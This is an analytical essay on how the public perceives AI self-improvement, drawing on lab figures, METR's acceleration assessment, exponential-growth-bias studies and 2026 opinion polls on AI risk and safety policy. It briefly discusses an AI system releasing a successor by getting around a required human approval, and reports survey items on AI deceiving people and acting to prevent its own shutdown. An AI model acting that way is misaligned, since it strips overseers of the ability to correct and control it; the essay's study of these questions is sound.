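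OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks that its staff give them. The Rundown AI reports that from March to October, the share completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. The average also hides large differences between types of task. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

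In September, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, though some of this may be changing. Researchers interviewed for the company's November report said humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

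### Whether progress is speeding up

Neither company's figures show *k*, because AI could do all of the research and still take as long over each generation as people did. A better clue is whether models now improve faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded that they do. Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

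Even a reliable doubling would not determine *k*. Suppose a company took 12 months to build one generation of AI and six to build the next. If every later generation also takes six months, the first ten take 66 months in total. If the time keeps halving, they take about 24. The two cases look identical until the third generation arrives.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers further acceleration a reasonable expectation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubling and calculates how much faster researchers must be working. Progress also comes from training models with more computing power, so doubling overall progress without extra hardware would require software to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labor, the increase in labor has to be the square of that, or four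 to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12. Cotra argues that if the help from AI keeps growing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Specialists differ widely on how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and says that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, and Redwood Research puts that requirement at about 40 times. A fourfold gain in productivity could therefore be most of the way to doubling the pace of progress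 or far short of it, depending on which estimate is right.

Access to the companies doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about their use of AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because its own earlier research had found calibrated answers to such questions hard to get. Outside experts have done no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and noted that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding, on which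 *k* most depends.

### Why "AI cannot improve itself" no longer works as a correction

"AI cannot improve itself" used to be a reasonable answer to someone who thought that a chatbot rewrites its own code overnight. It is still correct about that, but a listener may take it to cover every kind of self-improvement, including AI's part in AI research, where it is now wrong. Someone who believed it and then read that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research might reasonably stop trusting whoever said it.

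"AI is now improving itself" is misleading too, since it suggests that engineers now only watch. A fair summary would be that AI systems do a large and growing part of the work of building new ones, that people direct and supervise this work, and that specialists disagree about how far it will accelerate. This is harder to remember than either slogan, which makes it harder to use in a public message.

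Survey researchers have a similar problem. A quiz question about whether AI can improve itself would give informed and misinformed people the same score. Someone who answers yes might have read about Anthropic's figures or might believe in the overnight rewrite, and someone who answers no might know that the weights are fixed or might think that programmers write every rule by hand.

The right answer can also change quickly. In June 2026, *RSI Is the New AGI* described three futures that Anthropic had outlined. In the first, AI remains less capable than the best engineers. In the second, which Anthropic considered most likely, AI keeps speeding up the work while people stay in control of it. In the third, AI can improve itself. Five months after that article called recursive self-improvement distant, Cotra was writing about superintelligence within a year. Neither date settles the matter,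 but a textbook that listed self-improvement among the myths about AI could have been out of date by the time students read it.

### Exponential growth bias

People may also misjudge acceleration because they underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. For example, a pollution index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and at that rate it would pass 20,000 in another five. Often two-thirds of participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct value, and they did worse when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

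*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found the same bias in surveys of American households. Respondents imagined buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly installments, then estimated the total they would repay and the interest rate it implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may well say 20 percent. The true annual rate is about 35 percent, because the borrower repays gradually and has the full $1,000 for only the first month. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other differences. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the bias affects real decisions.

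The most relevant experiments for public policy come from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, ran three studies with Americans in late March 2020. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 32 in 15 days, but participants in the first study thought the virus added roughly the same number of cases each day. Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals did. In the other two studies, participants who were instructed to avoid the mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and, as a result, supported social distancing more.

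The instruction worked here although explanations had failed in 1975, perhaps because the tasks and wording differed. The most interesting result for AI is that a lesson about arithmetic changed support for a policy.

### Whether the bias explains doubts about takeoff

All three studies tested the bias on subjects other than AI, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge AI progress. In principle, the bias could affect those judgments even without self-improvement. If each generation is twice as capable as the last and *k* is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially. If *k* is below 1, ability grows even faster, and people might underestimate it more.

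Forecasts about software tasks give a rough way to check how well people judge accelerating improvement. METR usually measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50 percent success. In March 2024 this was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that about two years later, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16 hours, roughly 240 times as long. At 80 percent success, the figure for Mythos was just over three hours. The Next Web says that task length has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the 80 percent figure would rise from three hours to eight in about half a year.

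In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2037. Exponential growth bias can't fully explain so late a date. Task length rose from a few minutes in 2024 to three hours in 2026, or about an hour and a half each year. A person who extended that trend in a straight line would expect it to reach eight hours around 2029. The public's median was eight years later than that, while the experts' median, 2030, was closer. Many members of the public probably didn't know the trend, and others may have expected it to stop.

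Exponential growth bias should make people expect advanced AI later than it will arrive, but Americans have usually given earlier dates for AGI than experts have. Perhaps the bias affects only forecasts of specific, measurable quantities.

Even the direction of the error could depend on how people picture the process. Suppose a person learns that the first generation took 12 months and the second took 8.4. If she extrapolates linearly, she might subtract another 3.6 months each time. She would then expect the fourth generation to take just over a month and the fifth to take a negative amount of time. Linear extrapolation, which makes people underestimate a growing quantity, can also make them overestimate how fast a shrinking one disappears.

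People may also doubt a fast takeoff for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, such as expecting AI companies to run out of chips or data. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave the same reasons. A poll that records only whether people expect a quick transition doesn't distinguish these doubters from people who have never imagined how quickly repeated gains add up.

An experiment could separate the bias from beliefs about limits. Researchers could describe the example with a *k* of 0.7 and ask people how long ten generations would take. Answers far above 39 months would show the bias. The researchers could then ask whether real AI development would follow this pattern, and why. Someone who gets the arithmetic right but expects a chip shortage to push *k* above 1 has a belief about limits. First giving a random half of the participants an instruction like the one Lammers,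 Crusius and Gast used would also show whether better arithmetic makes people expect a faster takeoff.

In March 2020 anyone could see from the case counts that infections were multiplying, so the instruction brought people closer to the truth. But specialists dispute the growth rate of AI, so teaching people to expect exponential growth would correct an error if *k* is below 1 but create one if it is above 1.

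## From beliefs about self-improvement to a sense of danger

A person can expect AI to improve very quickly and look forward to it. To be afraid of self-improvement, she also needs some idea of how it would hurt anyone. Films such as *Terminator 2* offer one. Put as an argument, the lay case for danger has four premises:

1. AI changes its own abilities.
2. It does so without permission.
3. People cannot stop the result.
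4. The result will harm them.

No researcher appears to have asked lay people to set out their reasons in this way, so the argument is a reconstruction. It also requires all four premises to hold, so a person could find each one likely and still think the disaster less likely than not. If she gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is about 41 percent (0.8 to the fourth power).

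AI self-improvement can be dangerous even when it's permitted. If a company allows its AI to improve itself and then can't stop it, people are no safer than if nobody had allowed it. But a lack of permission suggests that control has already failed somewhere, and it may make the AI look like a wrongdoer.

The common folk theories of AI are consistent with some of these premises and contradict others. The table shows what each theory implies, though the people who hold it may never have drawn these conclusions.

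| Theory | AI changes its own abilities | Without permission | People cannot stop it | It will harm people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Blocks: programmers write every ability | Blocks: programmers decide what to write | Blocks: programmers can stop writing | Possible, if the programmers are careless or malicious |
| Database | Blocks: somebody has to add the contents | Open: the owner may collect data that nobody offered | Blocks: the owner can delete the contents | Possible, through wrong answers or leaked data |
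| Learner from users | Accepts: it changes as people use it | Partly accepts: nobody approves each lesson | Blocks: users can stop teaching it | Open: depends on what users teach it |
| Growing child | Accepts | Accepts, once the child is old enough | Open: parents lose control slowly | Open: depends on its upbringing |
| Mind with intentions | Accepts, if it wants to be more capable | Accepts | Open: depends on what it can do | Open: depends on what it wants |

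People who hold the script theory reject three of the premises, all because they believe programmers do all the work. If they stop believing that, all three objections fail.

Someone could hold any of these theories without believing that the result would be harmful. Even someone who believes that AI has intentions needs a reason to think they are bad. In films, the reason is usually hatred or a fear of being switched off. Salib's argument about paper clips relies on neither, only on a more capable system whose goals compete with someone else's for the same metal.

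### An update and two successors

"Permission" and "stop" are vague words, as an invented case shows. Suppose engineers update a chatbot overnight, and in the morning it writes better code and refuses some requests it accepted the day before. The AI has not changed its own abilities, although a user who thinks of it as a mind might believe it has. The company gave permission for the update but the users did not, and only the engineers can bring back the old version. A bad update could still hurt people, for instance by making the chatbot give dangerous medical advice, so an AI can cause harm without improving itself or getting out of control.

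Suppose an AI system designs, trains and tests the next model, and a committee of engineers reads its report and approves the release. This goes well beyond what Anthropic reported for August 2026. Strictly speaking, the system has changed its successor's abilities, not its own, but few lay people would find that comforting. Whether people can stop the result depends on the committee. It is a real safeguard if it has a week, independent test results and the authority to say no, but its approval adds very little if it has only an afternoon and a 900-page report that another AI has summarized.

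If the system releases the same model without the committee's approval, the case looks much more like a film. But the engineers might still notice within an hour and shut it down. It also matters why nobody signed off. The company may have dropped the approval step to save time, and so given permission in advance. But if the system got around a required approval, one safeguard has failed and others may too. The unapproved model itself need not be more harmful, since it could have exactly the same weights as the one the committee would have approved.

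Most Americans would probably still see a large difference between the two successors. Rutgers University found that fewer than one in ten would give an unsupervised AI the last word on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports a similar result for medical scans. Even if an AI tool read scans more accurately than a human, 81 percent would want both, and 3 percent would rely on AI alone. People may think that two readers catch more mistakes than one, or they may want a human decision for its own sake. It seems safe to guess that these answers also apply to AI research, although the questions were about decisions affecting individual people.

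### Dread, feelings and minds

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that how risky a hazard seems depends on more than its likely death toll. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)* describes how they mapped hazards on two axes, dread and the unknown. Dread is high for hazards that seem involuntary, uncontrollable and catastrophic. The unknown is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* lists three more features of dread: the unfair distribution of a risk, the difficulty of reducing it and the threat to future generations. It also mentions a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

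Self-improving AI would rank high on nearly all of these qualities. "Without permission" means involuntary, "cannot stop" means uncontrollable, and it happens inside companies, where the public can't observe it. A person can therefore find it frightening with hardly any theory of how it works, and without thinking it likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people greatly dread but consider fairly improbable.

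Slovic also described the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the quick good or bad feeling it evokes. *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk* quotes his example of the words "treasure" and "hate", which produce such feelings at once. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* contrasts risk as feelings with risk as analysis, in which people reason their way to a judgment. The four premises are an attempt at analysis. If people go by feelings instead, details such as the committee may matter less than wording. "Improvement" is a pleasant word, so "AI that improves itself" might sound safer than "AI that rewrites itself", even if both describe the same process.

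Mind perception is the tendency to see something as having mental capacities. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) divides these capacities into agency, such as planning, remembering and self-control, and experience, such as pain, joy and fear. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that in the study that popularized this distinction, people gave a social robot moderate agency, between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and about as much experience as a dead person. It also reviews a study in which people rated every robot, including humanlike ones, as having less agency than a frog. It's hard to imagine something with so little agency taking over the world, but these ratings were of robots, and a system that designs its own successor would seem to plan and act far more than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

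Agency ought to matter more for danger than experience, because a machine can do harm without feeling anything. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) supports this, linking perceived harm to an AI's autonomy. Yet many people think feelings would make AI dangerous too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. Perhaps people assume that a machine that can suffer can also resent its treatment. But 49 percent of the public also agreed that such an AI should have "computing rights", such as self-development. So at least some people think feelings would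 make an AI more dangerous but would still let it improve itself.

These ideas make different predictions about the invented cases. If dread matters most, fear should rise most when the committee disappears, because its approval makes the process seem controllable. If mind perception matters most, fear should rise earlier, when an AI system replaces the engineers as designer. If people mainly follow their feelings, a change of wording could matter as much as either of these changes. Researchers could test these predictions by randomly dividing a sample into thirds, describing a different case to each, and asking how dangerous it seems. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence on self-improvement comes from surveys that list it among other risks.

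### Reasons not to build advanced AI

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey has the most useful list. In it, Americans rated six risks of expert-level AI and six of superhuman AI as good or bad reasons not to develop the technology. The table shows the shares who chose "somewhat good" or "very good" for the risks closest to self-improvement and, for comparison, for unemployment. It also shows how answers varied with people's results on the firm's test of knowledge about current AI.

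| Reason not to develop | All | High score | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI: improving without human permission | 59% | 69% | 58% | 49% |
| Expert-level AI: mass unemployment | 61% | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| Superhuman AI: improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Superhuman AI: becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Superhuman AI: potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |

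The six risks of expert-level AI got similar ratings, with only five points between the lowest, improvement without permission, and the highest, AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways. The ratings for the risks of superhuman AI also fell within five points of each other. People who were judging each mechanism would probably see a bigger difference between human extinction and a change in society's values, which 61 percent called a good reason. The same respondents' ratings of benefits varied much more, with 83 percent calling curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 57 percent for creating new institutions. The simplest interpretation is that people who worry about advanced AI call almost any risk a good reason, so the 59 percent measures general worry more than a belief about self-improvement.

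A good objection to this interpretation is that similar averages can hide large differences between people, as *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) points out about research on AI risk in general. With 59 percent worried about improvement without permission and 66 percent about extinction, the share worried about both could be anywhere from 25 to 59 percent. At the high end, everyone who worries about improvement also worries about extinction, as general worry would predict. At the low end, many people must be distinguishing between the two, since they worry about only one. Bryson Gillette has the individual answers that would settle this but published only totals.

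Some people who did think about mechanisms would give the same flat ratings. Someone who accepts the four premises believes that unapproved improvement leads to loss of control and then to disaster, so she should call all three good reasons. Those beliefs can't explain why unemployment and military surveillance, which need no self-improvement, rated just as high, but confusion about the question might. Twenty-three percent called the possible extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others probably read "bad" as a description of extinction. Mistakes like this would pull all the ratings closer together.

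The rise from 59 percent for improvement without permission to 64 percent for improvement beyond human intervention is similarly hard to interpret, because any of several differences could account for it. Only "beyond intervention" implies that nobody can stop the process. The 64 percent figure also concerns superhuman AI, which is a more powerful technology and had been described to respondents as able to speed up its own improvement.

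### A knowledge test that counts fear as knowledge

People who scored higher on the knowledge test were more worried about every risk in the table. The difference was largest for extinction, which 79 percent of high scorers and 48 percent of low scorers called a good reason. One possible explanation is that people become more afraid of AI as they learn about it.

The test is partly responsible for this result. Respondents said whether AI could already do various things, such as recommend films, translate correctly, feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. They also got a point each for saying that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half got the deception question right, and fewer got the shutdown question right. Bryson Gillette may well be correct about both abilities. But a person who believes that AI lies and resists being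 switched off has already accepted much of the case that it is dangerous, so the score seems to explain fear of AI partly because it measures that fear.

Two points are enough to move a person between groups. A moderate score was 8 to 11 out of 16, and a high score was 12 or more. Someone who gets ten of the other 14 questions right is a moderate if she doubts that AI can deceive people or resist shutdown, and a high scorer if she believes both. The firm could easily recalculate the groups without those two questions. If high scorers were still much more worried, knowledge would be a better explanation of their worry.

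Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about benefits. Only 68 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91 percent of high scorers. Since few people are likely to oppose curing diseases, many low scorers may have chosen "not sure" or a neutral answer throughout, which would lower both their knowledge scores and their apparent worry. This probably explains only part of the pattern, because the groups differed by no more than nine percentage points on two other reasons, economic growth and competing with other countries.

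### Fear of machines and fear of people

By September 2026, several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, and pollsters were asking directly about the end of humanity. Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent of Americans were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

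Most of this fear apparently has little to do with AI improving itself. When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. At least 40 percent of Americans must therefore be concerned about human survival without choosing autonomous AI as the greater worry. Fear of misuse doesn't require any beliefs about self-improvement, because a terrorist could do great harm with an AI that never changes and always obeys. But a person could fear both, and someone who expects a dictator to use self-improving AI would have to choose "humans" or "agents" for a single fear.

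Many worries about AI are much more ordinary. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, says his greatest concern is the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictures trucks doing exactly what their owners want: "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7."

A *Politico* poll from the same month asked how large the risk is. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between September 13 and 15. Seventeen percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk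 or none. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

The 17 percent who were almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may still have thought that it probably won't. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said extinction was likely when The Argument, an American magazine, polled them in late May and early June. The samples differ, and the September polls followed new warnings from the industry, but the wording probably explains much of the gap between 27 and 73 percent, since The Argument asked about likelihood and Quinnipiac about concern. A person can be concerned about something she considers unlikely, as most people with fire insurance are. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional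 Risk Perception Measurement* describes a long tradition that treats beliefs about likelihood and severity as separate from feelings such as fear. Neither poll therefore measured risk perception as a whole.

### What Germans and AI experts expect

A German study separates self-improvement, loss of control and disaster better than these polls do. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), which first appeared as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI would do in ten years. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from -100 to 100, of how likely each development is and how much personal risk it carries.

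| In ten years | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can optimize itself | 45 | 58 | 43 | 30 |
| AI can recreate itself | 21 | 12 | 52 | 60 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | -24 | 57 | 44 |
| AI destroys humanity | -20 | -76 | 42 | 31 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |

Of the four premises, the public and experts agree on the one that AI will be able to change its own abilities, which experts expect even more than the public. They disagree about whether anyone can stop the result. The public leans toward expecting people to lose control, while the experts do not. Experts also rated self-optimization more favorably, at 58 for benefit and 29 for overall value, compared with the public's 12 and -10.

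Like Quinnipiac's respondents, the German public worried most about people, giving criminal misuse the highest risk rating of all 71 statements, at 68. They rated AI that can no longer be controlled 14 points riskier than AI that can optimize itself, which counts against the idea that people dislike everything about AI equally. The lowest rating was -23, for a humorous AI, making the spread far wider than in Bryson Gillette's American survey. But the German list included many harmless developments, whereas the American one included only things that would worry most people.

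The public saw slightly less personal risk in AI destroying humanity (42) than in AI optimizing itself (43), which looks absurd. Participants may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, or they may have reacted to each phrase without comparing it to the others. The researchers say that such brief scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful thought.

The averages also can't show whether the same people who expect self-optimization also expect a loss of control. Since everyone rated a random 15 statements, fewer than 50 members of the public are likely to have rated both. The experts' figures are imprecise too, because only about 25 of them rated each statement. "Optimize itself" could mean anything from routine adjustment during training to recursive self-improvement, and experts may have had the milder meaning in mind more often. The study's first version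 came out in 2024, before AI companies published figures on how much of their research AI does.

### Whether the fear comes first

A rival view reverses the causal order in the four premises. On this view, people first feel uneasy about AI or distrust the companies that make it, and then adopt whatever theory explains the feeling. For example, a woman who is angry at technology executives might hear that AI is rewriting itself, readily believe it, and later give it as the reason for her fear.

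The German data fit this view in one respect. If people judge AI by a general feeling, those who see a lot of risk in it should see little benefit, even though a technology can have both. The correlation between a person's average ratings of risk and benefit was -0.64 among the public but only -0.30 among the experts. The American survey fits it less well. Majorities accepted every listed benefit as a reason to develop advanced AI and every listed risk as a reason not to, so many people must have seen both sides. High scorers gave more weight than low scorers to the dangers and to most of the benefits, which is hard to explain by a single good or bad feeling.

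Between March and September 2026, AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face and company leaders called for a slowdown. Yet in Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was little changed, at 53 percent. If news about what AI systems can do shaped people's feelings, we might expect a larger change. But someone could become much more afraid of losing control of AI and still expect it to help in their daily life.

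Distrust of companies is common. In September, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. But distrust doesn't affect everyone's sense of danger in the same way. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought that industry leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. If the two samples are comparable, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. For people who see the warnings as marketing, distrust is a reason to be less afraid of self-improvement.

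Distrust can also be part of the theory, when it includes the motives of the people who built the system. Someone who believes that a company would never switch off a profitable AI has reason to think that nobody will stop the improved AI, whatever it can do. She would fear a successor that the committee approved almost as much as one it never saw, because she doesn't trust the committee. It may then be unclear whether her distrust or her theory came first.

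For other people the order matters, but the existing surveys can't show it because they asked all their questions at one time. Even on the simpler question of how seeing AI as human-like affects perceived risk, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the effect is direct or works through trust. The closest evidence that a better explanation can change a judgment about danger is still the lesson on exponential growth from the start of the pandemic. That threat was already in the news every day, and few people had to wonder whether it was real.

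## From a sense of danger to support for safety policy

A voter can support a safety policy without it affecting her vote. She might agree that the most powerful AI systems need an off switch because she can't think of a reason to object. She might prefer voluntary testing to a legal requirement. She might also choose a candidate for his plans on rents without knowing what he thinks about AI. Most polls on AI policy measure agreement, some measure preference, and only a few measure salience, or how much the issue matters to voters.

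### Agreeing with a rule and preferring it

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used several question formats in a single survey, which lets readers compare them. The institute, which favors regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11 and weighted the answers to match the population.

| Proposal | Format | In favor | Against, or for the alternative |
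|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | Agree or disagree | 84% | 7% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% |
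| Mandatory standards, or a temporary ban | Forced choice | 66% | 21% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | Forced choice | 63% | 17% |

The three agree-or-disagree statements got the most support. They offered respondents no alternative, which tends to raise agreement. But the format can't explain the whole gap in support between the off switch and required review, because an off switch is also easier to like than a review process, which sounds slow and expensive.

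A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, won 63 percent of voters against no regulation but only 21 percent against mandatory standards. About 42 percent of voters must therefore prefer a ban to no regulation without preferring it to standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them.

This may explain the high support for a pause in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 percent must have backed both. The 64 percent is close to the share who chose the AI Policy Institute's ban over no regulation, so many who supported the pause may have wanted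 some kind of safeguard rather than a pause in particular.

Two of the institute's questions about local data centers described the ban in identical words but offered different alternatives, so comparing them shows how the alternative affected support for the ban. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban, compared with 38 percent when the data center came with guardrails. The guardrails covered job protections such as retraining as well as safety, so concern about work may explain part of the difference.

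Forced choices can also push people toward an answer. The institute described its standards option as a way to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons and keep AI from evading human control, while the option with no regulation left users responsible for anything illegal. Most people would find that choice easy, and the margin was 70 points. The margin fell to 43 points when the choice was between required and voluntary review, which is closer to the real dispute in Washington.

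Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports an even more leading choice. Seventy-seven percent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23 percent wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. Respondents who thought a company could be both fast and careful could not say so. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so the published result also shows no unsure respondents, whereas roughly 12 to 22 percent were unsure in the AI Policy Institute's forced choices.

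### Slower, but not stopped

By September 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development, and the public largely agreed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The preference for a slowdown over a stop fits the AI Policy Institute's results, in which standards had more support than a ban.

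*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the research center AP-NORC. The respondents came from a panel recruited by random sampling, so the poll is better evidence about the whole population than an opt-in survey. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were satisfied with the pace.

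Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offers a rough check on whether some of the 64 percent had no real opinion and simply picked the answer that sounded prudent. In February, 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", but 63 percent still said that AI was advancing too quickly. The shares who said "about right" (19 percent) and "too slowly" (2 percent) were lower than in the AP-NORC poll. The surveys were seven months apart and worded differently, but the comparison suggests that people without an opinion, if they have to choose, are more likely to say that the pace is fine than that it is too fast.

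People who say AI is moving too fast may not support any particular policy. The AP-NORC poll came closer to measuring policy support by asking what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about half gave the same importance to technological innovation and slightly fewer to competition with China. Respondents were evidently not calling everything important, but they rated each priority separately, so they never had to decide how far they would let China catch up in return for more control. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason not to slow down.

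### Why few people vote on it

In The Argument's poll of registered voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but Jain reports that only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

Thinking that AI will probably end humanity appears to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading political issue. If 27 percent of voters expected extinction and 25 percent did so without ranking AI in their top two issues, about 2 percent expected extinction and ranked AI that high. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73), though rounding makes both shares imprecise.

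Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as already the most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI to abortion. Before 2022, polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient.

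Another reason is that voters could name only a small number of issues. Someone who can't pay her rent may rank the cost of living and health care first and AI third, even if AI frightens her more than either. She might also see no way to use her vote to influence AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. If both candidates say the same thing about AI or say nothing, even a voter who cares a great deal about it has to decide on other grounds.

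In 2023, less than 1 percent of people considered AI the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The rise to 6 percent is probably smaller than it looks, because the later figure counts people who put AI in their top two issues. The Argument finished its poll in early June 2026, before company leaders called for a slowdown, so the share may have risen since. Three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

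### Whether support depends on a folk theory

The AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch didn't specify how the switch would work. It could mean cutting power to a data center, withdrawing access to a model, or controlling the specialized chips the model needs. People with different theories of AI would agree with the statement. Those who think programmers write every ability can picture an ordinary safety feature, like the stop button on an escalator, while those who expect AI to redesign itself may see the switch as humanity's last defense.

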